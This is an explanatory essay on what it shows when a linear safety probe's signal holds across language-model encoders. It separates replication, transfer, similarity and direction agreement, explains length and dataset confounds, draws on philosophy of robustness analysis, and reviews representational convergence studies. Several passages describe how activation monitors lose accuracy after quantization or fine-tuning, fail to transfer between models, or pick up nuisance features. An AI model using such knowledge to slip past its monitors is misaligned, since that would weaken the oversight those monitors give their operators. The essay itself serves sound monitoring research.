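# What invariance of a safety signal across representations does and does not show

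## What it means for a safety signal to hold across representations

A safety signal is a number that researchers compute from a model's internal state to track a safety-relevant property, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer is deceptive. Companies use these signals to monitor language models because computing them takes far less processing than having a second model read every conversation. When researchers find a signal in one model, they usually look for it in others. If they find it there too, they may call it invariant or robust, and they tend to take this as evidence that they have found something real.

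Saying that a safety signal holds in another model can mean at least four different things. A signal sometimes repeats because it tracks safety, but it can also repeat for reasons that have little to do with safety.

### From a text to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, a list of numbers, for every token. To get one vector for the whole text, called its *representation*, a researcher picks a layer and either takes the vector at the last token or averages the vectors of several tokens. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt, which gave vectors of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers depending on the model. An *encoder* is any model that turns inputs into representations.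 It may be a sentence-embedding model, which is usually smaller than a language model and is trained to give sentences of similar meaning similar vectors, or it may be a layer of a language model.

The relative positions of texts are most of what matters in a representation. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven sentence encoders on pairs of prompts that share nearly all their words but differ in safety, such as a question about how to gut a fish and the same question about a human. Two such pairs, with invented coordinates, are enough for a toy example in two dimensions.

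| Prompt | Label | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to gut a fish | safe | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| How to kill a Python process | safe | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−5, 0) |
| How to gut a human | unsafe | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| How to kill a person | unsafe | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−5, 2) |

In encoder A the first coordinate happens to track harm and the second tracks the verb.

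A *linear probe* scores a representation x by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates and adding a constant: score = w · x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The vector w is the probe's *direction*. The score rises as x moves along w and stays the same as x moves at right angles to w.

Researchers mostly choose w in one of two ways. In logistic regression, they convert each score into a probability that the text is unsafe, then adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labelled examples as well as possible. In the simpler *difference of means* method, they average the representations in each class and subtract the safe average from the unsafe one. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this method in *The Geometry of Truth* to separate true statements from false ones. In encoder A, the unsafe average is (2, 0.5) and the safe average is (0, 0.5), so w = (2, 0). With b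 set to zero, both unsafe prompts score 4 and both safe prompts score 0.

Such scores are usually evaluated by *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all pairs of one unsafe and one safe text in which the unsafe text scores higher, with ties counting as half. The probe ranks all four of encoder A's pairs correctly, so its AUROC there is 1. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score safe texts higher than unsafe ones. AUROC does not depend on the score threshold an operator sets for raising an alarm. When Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another, although AUROC there was still between 0.67 and 0.84.

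The average of one class is only a location, and subtracting the average of another class from it gives a direction. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, scored chatbot responses by their closeness to the average safe response alone. On two collections with human labels, this gave an AUROC of 0.457 to 0.545, which is close to guessing, while the difference of means reached 0.588 to 0.738 on the same representations.

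Even within a single model, a safety signal may not have a single direction. Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression, unlike the difference of means, tilts away from the direction of interest when an unrelated feature varies along an axis that is not at right angles to it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) fitted three kinds of linear probe to predict what a model does when its instructions conflict. All three worked, with peak balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two classes) between 0.81 and 0.97, but their directions were geometrically distinct.

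### Four claims under one name

Encoder B in the table is encoder A rotated by 90 degrees, so it holds exactly the same information. Real models can differ in this way too, because their behaviour does not determine which way their internal axes point. Lee and Kondor (2026) proved in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models give identical outputs, then under standard conditions their final-layer representations are related by an invertible affine map, a combination of turning, mirroring, stretching and shifting. Every linear probe on one model then has a counterpart on the other, with different weights, that gives each input the same score.

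*Replication* means fitting a new probe, with labels, on another encoder and finding the signal again. In encoder B the class averages are (−0.5, 2) and (−0.5, 0), the new direction is (0, 2), and AUROC is again 1. Kadadekar's study is a replication. It tested four encoders, with vectors of 384 to 2,048 numbers, on three collections of responses, and the difference of means beat chance in all twelve combinations. Vectors of different lengths cannot be compared directly, so such a result does not show whether the encoders have anything in common beyond the classes being separable in each.

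*Transfer* means using a probe from one model on another model without any new labels. Encoder A's probe, (2, 0), gives the two safe prompts in encoder B scores of 0 and −2 and gives the two unsafe prompts the same scores, so the AUROC is 0.5. The same thing happens with real models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and vectors of the same length. On trivia questions, the moved probes did no better than chance, although probes fitted and used on the same model typically did well.

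Someone who knew how the space had rotated could rotate the probe the same way. Rotating (2, 0) by 90 degrees gives (0, 2), the direction that worked in encoder B. To estimate the rotation or work around it, researchers run unlabelled inputs, called *anchors*, through both models and use them to match the two sets of representations. Alpman and Altun (2026) used 600 neutral sentences as their basic anchor set in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*

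*Representational similarity* concerns how two models arrange a whole set of inputs, and measuring it requires no safety labels. Two models are similar if texts that are close together in one are also close together in the other, and several formulas measure this. Encoders A and B are perfectly similar because they differ only by a rotation, which preserves every distance. Encoder C is B with the verb axis stretched fivefold. In A and B, the nearest neighbour of the fish prompt is the other safe prompt, about the Python process, but in C it is the prompt about gutting a human. All four prompts have a different nearest neighbour in C than in A, so A and C score zero on a measure that counts shared nearest neighbours.

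A new probe on encoder C still separates the classes perfectly, along (0, 2). The probe from A still scores 0.5 on C, and the two probes' directions are perpendicular. Replication is therefore the only form of invariance that holds between A and C. A team that successfully fits a new probe on each of five encoders has shown replication, but would need other experiments to show more.

The remaining claim, *agreement of directions*, is about how closely the vectors themselves align. It makes sense only where two models share a coordinate system, usually because both descend from the same base model. Researchers use this comparison to study emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on narrowly harmful examples. They fine-tune copies of one model on different harmful data and check whether the resulting vectors are nearly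 parallel.

A probe can also transfer between representations whose directions differ. If encoder A is rotated by 30 degrees instead of 90, its old probe gives the safe prompts 0 and −1 and the unsafe prompts about 3.5 and 2.5, so it still ranks both unsafe prompts above both safe ones. Tsatsos found a similar result in practice. The difference-of-means directions of four base models and eight successors trained from them were 17 to 35 degrees apart, but the AUROC of the original base-model probe changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

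Part of the reason an old probe can still work is geometric. If each class forms a round cloud with the same spread, and the direction between the class centres turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation, which is 87% at 30 degrees. AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the class centres along the probe, in units of spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 30-degree turn would therefore lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87.

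### What "in the data" can mean

When a safety signal survives a change of encoder, one possible explanation is that it comes from the data. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 conversations in which one language model tried to talk another past its safeguards. They traced each conversation as a path through representation space and used the path's shape to predict whether the attack had succeeded. They compared an encoder that counted words with a large embedding model. Both reached an AUROC of 0.991 on the full conversations because successful and failed attacks differed in length. Failed attacks ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. When they cut every conversation to six turns, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, and the choice of encoder still made no meaningful difference. Ozmen and Majumdar suggest that the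 remaining structure may be "a property of the data rather than the encoder".

"Data" in such a sentence has three possible meanings. The first is the texts that the researchers scored. The figure of 0.991 is a clear case, because it comes from the number of turns in a transcript, which anyone can count without an encoder. The number of turns is a *nuisance feature*, a property that predicts the label in a test set without being what the label is about. Topic and source can also be nuisance features. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) took 300 harmful prompts from one public dataset and 300 harmless ones from another, and warns that a probe could be detecting the difference between the datasets. In Kadadekar's study, response length reached an AUROC of 0.595 on one collection. That score is the same whichever encoder is used, so it is fully invariant, but it reflects only the length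 of the response.

The word can also refer to the models' training corpora. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made the four reasoning models in Tsatsos's study by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 samples, so anything the reasoning models have in common might come from those samples. The harmfulness signal must predate the fine-tuning, because probes on the base models already scored 0.88 to 0.93, but the base models may well have learned from many of the same web pages.

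Alternatively, the signal may come from the world that the texts describe. For example, gutting a fish is cooking while gutting a human is a crime, whichever language or website describes it. A model trained on an entirely separate collection of documents could therefore still learn the difference.

A safety signal may hold across representations because of a cue in the scored texts, because the models were trained on shared corpora, or because it reflects something in the world. If the signal depends only on the cue, it should vanish when researchers rewrite the test set to remove it. If it comes from the shared corpora, it should be missing from a model that wasn't trained on them. A signal that reflects the world should survive both changes.

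A safety signal may be invariant across models for four reasons, and more than one can apply at once. The models may have converged on the same facts because they represent the same world. Similar architectures, or the measure of agreement itself, may produce high scores even where the models share little of substance. The models may have learned the signal from the same training data. Or the test set may contain a nuisance feature that any encoder would register. Under the second explanation, unlike the other three, the signal need not be present in the world, the training data or the test set.

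### Monitors and evidence

The difference between replication and transfer affects both cost and safety for a company that runs a monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to the use of probes in public versions of Gemini to detect cyberattack requests. A probe adds little computation because the model computes its internal vectors anyway, but the probe's weights are specific to one model's coordinates. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) presents a monitor for one model and leaves transfer to other deployed systems as an open question. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also reports harm probes for only one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

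When the model changes, someone may have to collect labelled examples, choose a layer, and fit and validate a probe again. Alpman and Altun consider this better than transfer if the original labelled texts are available. Transfer is for cases where the texts no longer exist, cannot cross a privacy boundary, or belong to an outside vendor.

A monitor can also fail without any change of model family. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes on two models and then updated the models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of test cases after quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, and in 43% to 54% after lightweight fine-tuning. New probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the signal was still present but the frozen probes detected it less well. An operator who took the signal's presence as evidence that the old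 probes still worked would be running a weakened filter.

Researchers also use invariance as evidence. Tsatsos, whose confidence intervals are too narrow for technical reasons, asks readers to rely on the agreement across four model families and on a second test set. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, studied unsafe prompts in an image generator's text encoder and report that their trends "also hold for other text encoders". Repeats like these guard well against a fluke in one model, but less well against the effects of anything the models share. How much models from different families share depends on what counts as a family. If a *model family* means models from one developer that share a design and usually much of their training data, Tsatsos tested two families rather than four, because three of the base models are versions of Qwen2.5 and the fourth is Llama 3.1.

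## When agreement among several models counts as evidence

The usual argument from agreement assumes independent sources, so it matters whether Tsatsos's base models belong to four families or two. Philosophers of science have debated that argument for decades under the name *robustness analysis*, which means changing a model or method and checking whether a result still holds. Their examples come mostly from ecology, physics and climate science, but a safety researcher who tries a second encoder is reasoning the same way.

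### Independent routes to one result

Every mathematical model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications, so a result may come from the biology or from one of the simplifications. In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, it probably does not depend on any one simplification. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". One such result is the Volterra principle, that a pesticide that kills both predators and prey will leave more prey and fewer predators. The early models assumed, among other things, that predators never get full. The result still held when later modellers added satiation, let prey hide, or simulated each animal separately.

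In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt calculated how likely several methods are to mislead at once (Schupbach, *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*). If each of n methods misleads with probability p, and they fail independently, the probability that they all mislead together is pⁿ. Four such methods that each mislead 10% of the time would all mislead together once in 10,000 trials. Wimsatt also warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when researchers wrongly assume that their methods are independent (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, *Robustness analysis*, 2023).

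Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that models chosen by Levins's method cannot be independent. Levins asks for models that share a biological assumption, and that assumption may be producing the result in all of them. Their agreement may reflect only "something common among the frameworks" and reveal nothing about the animals. The models are not logically independent either. If one assumes that animals mate at random and another assumes that like mates with like, they cannot both be true.

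Agreement among several models would be enough to establish a result if researchers knew that one of the models was true, even without knowing which, because the true model would also imply the result. Houkes and colleagues use Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated residents have preferences about who lives near them, to show how demanding this condition is. A result may hold no matter how far the residents can see. But to conclude that it holds in a real city, a modeller needs some reason to think that the model describes that city when set to one of those distances.

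Michael Weisberg answered Orzack and Sober in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). In his account, modellers find a result that several models share, identify the structure they have in common, and state a theorem that, other things being equal, the result follows where that structure is present. They then look for conditions that break the link. Weisberg holds that even if nobody has tested such a theorem directly, it has some support from whatever evidence justified using that kind of mathematics for that kind of system. This concedes a good deal to the critics. As Harris (2021) points out in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, Weisberg also wrote that robustness analysis identifies these theorems but does not confirm them.

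Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni argued in 2010 that agreement among models can raise confidence in a result if the models differ in the false assumptions that modellers add to make the mathematics solvable. They accepted that the core assumptions still need their own empirical support. Similarly, a researcher whose probes find a signal at several layers, and with several ways of averaging tokens, has good reason to think that the signal does not come from one arbitrary choice of layer or average.

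Harris objects that this argument is appealing because it resembles reasoning about measuring instruments. Suppose someone steps on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers and they all show 300 pounds. The person's weight causes each reading, and there is no reason to expect the same fault in every scale, so 300 pounds is almost certainly right. No such causal process connects real animals to the output of an ecological model, so the truth of a result does not by itself explain why the models agree on it. The models also fail Kuorikoski and colleagues' test of independence, because once one model with the shared assumption has produced the result, anyone would expect the next model with that assumption to produce it too.

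Encoders are more like scales than ecological models, because the input text does cause the output vector. If five encoders separate two sets of texts, the sets almost certainly differ in some way. But the argument from scales also requires that unreliable instruments err at random, a condition Harris takes from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. Instruments that accurately measure the same wrong feature will also agree, as Ozmen and Majumdar's two encoders did when both measured the length of the conversations.

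### What a shared confound does to the count

Suppose a team wants to know whether a signal tracks harmfulness. If it does, every encoder will give a positive result. If it doesn't, there is a 30% chance that the test set contains a confound, such as a difference in length, that makes every encoder give a positive result anyway. Without the confound, each encoder independently has a 5% chance of giving a false positive.

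If the signal is not real, the probability that all n encoders are positive is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05ⁿ. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the signal is real than if it is not. Since a real signal always makes every encoder positive, the ratio here is 1 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05ⁿ).

| Encoders, all positive | Probability if the signal is not real | Likelihood ratio | Ratio if the team assumes independence |
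|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.335 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.302 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 3.3 | 79 |
| More | never below 0.3 | never above 1/0.3, about 3.3 | grows without limit |

A team that starts with even odds should be 75% confident after one encoder and 77% after four. If it treats the four as independent and raises the likelihood ratio of 2.985 to the fourth power, it will be 99% confident.

Extra encoders add so little evidence because they only help rule out chance positives. When one encoder is positive but the signal is not real, the confound is present about 90% of the time (0.3/0.335), and it makes all the other encoders positive too.

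Agreement is stronger evidence when a shared confound is unlikely. If the probability of one is 0.01 instead of 0.3, a second encoder raises the ratio from 17 to 80, and the ceiling is 100. Disputes over whether agreement is good evidence are therefore largely about the probability of a shared confound. Counting the encoders that agree cannot settle them, since the encoders would agree with or without one.

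The same thing happens when models give numerical ratings and researchers average them. Suppose that n raters have errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The variance of the average error contains n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of rσ², all divided by n²:

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

For m independent raters the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

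m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide as much evidence as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent raters. Adding more models would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, and that limit is about 1.7 here. With a correlation of 0.1, the same nine models would be equivalent to five independent raters. The 0.6 is only illustrative, but the errors of real language models do correlate. In the harmfulness example, the encoders' false positives have a correlation of 0.85, so four encoders are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

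The r in this formula is the correlation between errors, which may be very different from the correlation between ratings. Two raters who are always right give perfectly correlated ratings and make no errors. Estimating r therefore requires some items for which researchers know the right answer.

### Eliminating a rival explanation

Schupbach thinks agreement among results is persuasive because each result eliminates another explanation, not because the results are independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water. Brown and others later saw the same motion with other kinds of pollen, with inorganic particles, and in different fluids and containers. In the early twentieth century Jean Perrin used these results to support Albert Einstein's explanation that the fluid's molecules were hitting the grains. As Schupbach points out, the experiments were not independent.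 Many shared nearly all their apparatus, and anyone who had seen several kinds of pollen move would expect the next kind to move as well. But each experiment eliminated an alternative to Einstein's explanation. When inorganic particles moved too, for example, a vital force in pollen could no longer explain the motion.

Schupbach turned this idea into a set of formal conditions in 2018, which Harris (2025) sets out in *Robustness Reexamined*. Researchers have already detected a result in one or more ways, and both their favoured hypothesis and a rival explain those detections. They then find a new method for which the favoured hypothesis makes a positive result almost certain and the rival makes a negative one almost certain. If the result is positive, the favoured hypothesis becomes more probable. The new method can be very similar to the old ones, as long as it differs in the respect that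 leads the rival to predict a negative result.

In the harmfulness example, a fifth encoder fails this test because the confound would produce a positive result as reliably as a real signal would. Suppose the team instead rewrites the texts to remove the confound, and a false signal then appears only 5% of the time. If the signal is not real, the probability of a positive result on both the original and the rewritten texts is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.05², or about 0.017. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 60, compared with a maximum of 3.3 for any number of encoders on the original texts.

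Harris accepts this account for Brownian motion but argues that it fails for many scientific models. Eric Winsberg had applied it to climate models that represent cloud formation in different ways. Suppose two such models both put the climate's sensitivity above 2°C. Winsberg thought the second model rules out the possibility that the first one's treatment of clouds produced the result. Harris replies that the climate's real sensitivity cannot explain a model's output unless the model is adequate to detect it. The favoured hypothesis must therefore be that the sensitivity is above 2°C and that both models are adequate, not merely lucky.

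The account fails whether or not the difference in cloud treatment matters, so we can reject it without knowing which case applies. If the difference matters, at most one of the models can be adequate, so the favoured hypothesis is certainly false. If it does not matter, the models are bound to give the same answer, so no rival hypothesis predicts that they will disagree.

Harris illustrates the dilemma with two rooms of people who all name the same murderer. In Room A at most one person saw the crime, so the explanation for their agreement cannot be that they are all witnesses, but the agreement may still be good evidence. If the investigator knows that exactly one of them is a witness and has no reason to suspect collusion, each further person who names the same suspect makes it more likely that the witness has named that suspect. In Room B either everyone saw the crime or nobody did, and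 they have all promised to give the same answer, so questioning more than one of them adds no evidence.

The Room A half of the dilemma has little force against encoders, because two encoders can both register harm correctly without being competing theories of what it is. Room B is the greater worry, because encoders with similar training may be bound to agree whether or not they register harm. Even the more hopeful reasoning in Room A depends on knowing that one of the people is a witness, which is close to Orzack and Sober's condition that one of the models must be true. For a safety signal, we need some reason, apart from the agreement, to believe that at least one of the encoders responds to harm.

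### A reversal in a study of writing

In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) asked whether people's writing changes more over the years than text from language models does. They collected 6,086 academic abstracts, Reddit posts and news articles by 412 authors, and had language models write a counterpart to each from the same topic keywords and target length. They averaged the representations of each author's documents within each year, then added up the distances between consecutive years' averages to get a total they called *drift*.

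In their main comparison, Cao and colleagues used three language models (DeepSeek V1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) and three representations. MiniLM is a small neural sentence encoder. The lexical representation counts words, gives more weight to rarer ones, and compresses the counts to ten numbers. The third representation consists of 20 hand-picked features covering personality, sentiment and style. In a separate check on six language models, they replaced MiniLM with E5-Large, a larger neural sentence encoder.

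| Representation | Authors who drifted more than their model counterpart | Rival explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 75% to 85% | (starting point) |
| E5-Large | 68% on average | MiniLM has a quirk |
| Weighted word counts | 20% to 33% | The order depends on the kind of representation |
| 20 hand-picked features | 76% to 97% | Only neural sentence encoders give this order |

The result persisted with a second encoder, E5-Large. It should have disappeared if it had come from a quirk of MiniLM, so Cao and colleagues reasonably conclude that the pattern is not an artefact of one particular encoder. But both models are neural sentence encoders, so comparing them could not test for an effect that such encoders share.

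The word counts could have disagreed with the two neural encoders, and they did. Both encoders found that people's writing changes more than a model's, but the word counts reversed that order. Anyone who had simply claimed that people's writing changes more would have to give up the claim. Cao and colleagues claim more narrowly that people change more in meaning, while models mainly vary their wording. This fits all the results, but it means the word counts no longer test the claim about meaning, since they measure something else. Had they agreed with the encoders, it would have been tempting to present them as a third confirmation. A representation is a fair test only if researchers decide beforehand what result would count against their claim. Compressing the word counts to ten numbers might also have contributed to the reversal, and using more dimensions would help to check this.

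The hand-picked features also produce the original order, so the order does not seem to depend on using a neural sentence encoder. But the features' agreement with the neural encoders may be due more to text length than to personality or sentiment. Cao and colleagues did not put the features on a common scale before measuring distances, and one of the features is the number of words. A feature that varies by hundreds can outweigh a sentiment score that varies between −1 and 1. Length may also have varied more among the human texts, because the Reddit posts ran to as many as 1,500 words, whereas the generation settings limited the models to 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words.

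Comparing the four representations does not test another possible explanation, that people's documents are simply more varied, in no particular order. Yearly averages of varied documents lie further apart than yearly averages of similar ones, even if the author never changes. In MiniLM's space, the human and model paths were about equally winding, which fits this explanation as well as it fits real change over time. Shuffling the years would help to distinguish the two, and needs only one encoder. Shuffling should make the path longer if writers change gradually, because neighbouring years should then be more alike than distant ones, but it should make little difference if the documents are merely varied.

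### Reliability and validity

Researchers who measure attitudes or abilities distinguish *reliability*, whether repeated measurements agree, from *validity*, whether they are correct. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. Nine models from eight laboratories placed 80 political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10, such as statist to pro-market. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and it stayed there as the panel grew from five models to nine.

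Gara calls this reliability and argues that no statistic computed from the models alone can show whether they are right or share a mistake. On average, each model's scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.90 with those of the other models. These figures cannot go into the formula for the effective number of raters, because it needs correlations between errors rather than scores, and nobody can calculate the errors without knowing the parties' true positions.

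Gara tested one rival explanation within the panel. If the models shared a specifically American bias, those from the United States should disagree with those from China more than with one another. The extra disagreement was at most a third of a point on any scale. Gara gives this result little weight, since all nine models might have learned the same bias from English-language media.

When the right answers are known, researchers can check how often an agreed answer is wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples each time a model faced a question. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and the 48% figure concerns one model agreeing with itself. But in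 a smaller comparison, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Agreement still predicted correctness in every setting tested, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

Safety probes have an advantage over Gara's panel because researchers usually test them against labelled texts. A high AUROC therefore shows agreement with the labels, not just between encoders. But it shows this only for the test set, where a nuisance feature such as text length may also match the labels.

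In Gara's most informative check, a pilot, one model scored 117 placements twice, first from memory and then from the parties' own documents and other cited sources. The two scores for a placement differed by 3.7 points on average, whereas the average gap between different models was only about 2 points.

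## The view that models converge because they describe the same world

Some researchers think that neural networks develop similar representations because they all respond to the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version of this view. It proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and training gradually recovers whatever casts them.

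If the hypothesis is true and covers harm and deception, then a safety signal that appears in many models probably reflects something outside them.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by how many nearest neighbours they shared. Models that performed well on more of 19 visual tasks also resembled one another more. They then ran Wikipedia captions through language models and the matching images through vision models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes how much of this convergence is real. Even taken at face value, the highest score between language and vision was 0.16 out of 1, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues leave open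 whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes of convergence. The first is that developers train models for more and more tasks. Each task rules out the representations that cannot support it, so fewer remain for a model that has to do many things. The second is capacity. If there is a best representation, two large networks can both reach it, while two small ones may be unable to express it and may settle on different approximations. The third is a bias towards simplicity. A very large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple fits, which are fewer.

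Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that these causes explain why models' representations might become more similar, but not why they are similar at all. The causes also don't inherently lead to truth. If developers trained every model on the same false reports, more tasks, more capacity and a bias toward simple solutions would help the models converge on the falsehoods. The connection to the world has to come through the data, and Huh and colleagues derive it for an idealised case.

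### From co-occurrence to geometry

The idealised world is a sequence of separate events, some of which tend to happen close together. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose we draw pairs of events that happened close together in time. The first event is lightning in 2% of the pairs, the second is rain in 10%, and both are true of 1%. If lightning and rain were unrelated, both would be true of only 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%, of the pairs. The actual share is five times that, so the PMI of lightning and rain is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61. PMI is zero for unrelated events and negative for events that occur together less often than chance would predict.

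A *contrastive learner* is a model that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. It gives each observation a vector and scores a pair by the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. Suppose that half of its training pairs are real and half are random. Lightning with rain makes up 1% of the real pairs and 0.2% of the random ones, so the odds that such a pair is real are five to one. The ideal score is the logarithm of the odds, which here is log 5, the same as the PMI. If there were ten random pairs for every real one, the odds for every pair would be ten times lower and every score would fall by log 10. An ideal learner's inner products therefore equal the PMI plus a constant:

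f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

To extend this from observations to events, Huh and colleagues assume that each event produces exactly one observation and that no two events produce the same one, so an observation preserves all the information about its event. Lightning and rain then appear together in photographs exactly as often as they do in sentences, because both match how often they occur together in the world. A learner trained on photographs and another trained on sentences will therefore have the same inner products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels out when we calculate distances, so any two events will be the same distance apart in both learners' representations.

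The derivation needs one more condition because inner products cannot reproduce every possible table of numbers. Huh and colleagues prove that inner products can reproduce the PMI table if the world is smooth enough. Their proof assumes, among other things, that no two different events occur together more often than chance, but lightning and rain do. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the result may still hold in more realistic worlds.

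The assumption that observations preserve all information is harder to defend. A photograph of someone handing over an envelope does not show whether it contains a bribe. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph. They suggest that where observations lose information, models will agree only up to a limit set by the information the observations share. In a preliminary test, they had a language model summarise detailed image captions at different lengths, and the longer captions matched the images better.

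"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses colour as its main example with real data. It counts how often colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, then uses the resulting pointwise mutual information (PMI) values to place the colours in a three-dimensional space. It also builds a three-dimensional arrangement from a language model's representations of 20 colour words. Both arrangements roughly match how people perceive colour, although the language model learned only from text.

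### Galaxies and molecules

Galaxies are a better test of the hypothesis than photographs and captions from the web, which are a weak test because people choose what to photograph and then write about it. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) compared how models represent the same galaxies as recorded by different instruments. Most of the models had been trained on everyday images or text that included few galaxies, if any. The exceptions were AstroPT, trained on telescope images, and Specformer, trained on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength.

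The most telling comparison is between Specformer, which was trained without images, and the image models, which were trained without spectra. For each image model, Borrell and colleagues measured how well a linear probe could predict a galaxy's mass, star formation rate and redshift, which indicates distance. Within each model family, the models that allowed better predictions also shared more nearest neighbours with Specformer. Web text seems unlikely to have produced this result. The simplest explanation is that both kinds of model represent physical differences between galaxies.

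Borrell and colleagues also took 21 pairs of image models and removed the directions that their probes used to predict the physical properties. This made the two models in every pair less similar, while removing random directions did not. At least some of the agreement therefore involved the physical properties themselves.

The evidence that models converge as they get larger was weaker. Larger models were more alike in 60 of 96 comparisons (62%), where chance would give half. DINOv3, a family of vision models in which a large model trains smaller ones, mostly showed the opposite trend. Its larger students became more like their teacher but less like the other models. Their physical predictions held steady or improved, so a model can diverge from others without getting worse at describing the world.

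Some of the same researchers then asked whether a probe would transfer between models that represent galaxies similarly. Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, tested 36 models on images and spectra from several surveys. In all 139 comparisons, the neighbourhoods matched better than chance at some layer. This remained largely true when they removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so those properties alone do not explain the match.

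They then fitted redshift probes on representations of images from one survey and tested them on representations of the same galaxies from another. Within a survey, the probes explained about half of the variation in redshift, with an average R² of 0.503. Between surveys, every R² was negative, which is worse than guessing the average redshift for every galaxy. R² falls when a probe's predictions are all too high by the same amount, but AUROC does not, so some of these probes may still have ranked the galaxies fairly well, even though their predictions were unusable without correction. Agreement between surveys was also not a good guide to which layer to probe. In all eight comparisons, the layer at which the surveys matched best gave worse physical predictions than a layer chosen with labelled data.

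This is the clearest evidence that the shared-world view can be right about galaxies without supporting transfer. Even if the world determines which galaxies are alike, it does not determine which direction in a model's representation encodes redshift.

Models of matter also show some convergence. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of characters and others as a set of atomic positions, yet their representations were significantly similar. Models that were better at predicting a material's energy had representations more like the best model's. On structures very different from their training data, however, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Models can therefore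 also agree because they fail in the same way, so when several encoders agree on an unfamiliar kind of attack, a safety team should check that they are still accurate.

### What a perfect fit would guarantee

The derivation from PMI concerns an ideal contrastive learner, but most language models learn by predicting the next token. For them, the closest thing to a proof of convergence comes from *identifiability theory*, the study of how far a model's outputs determine its internals. Lee and Kondor's proof about models with identical outputs is one such result.

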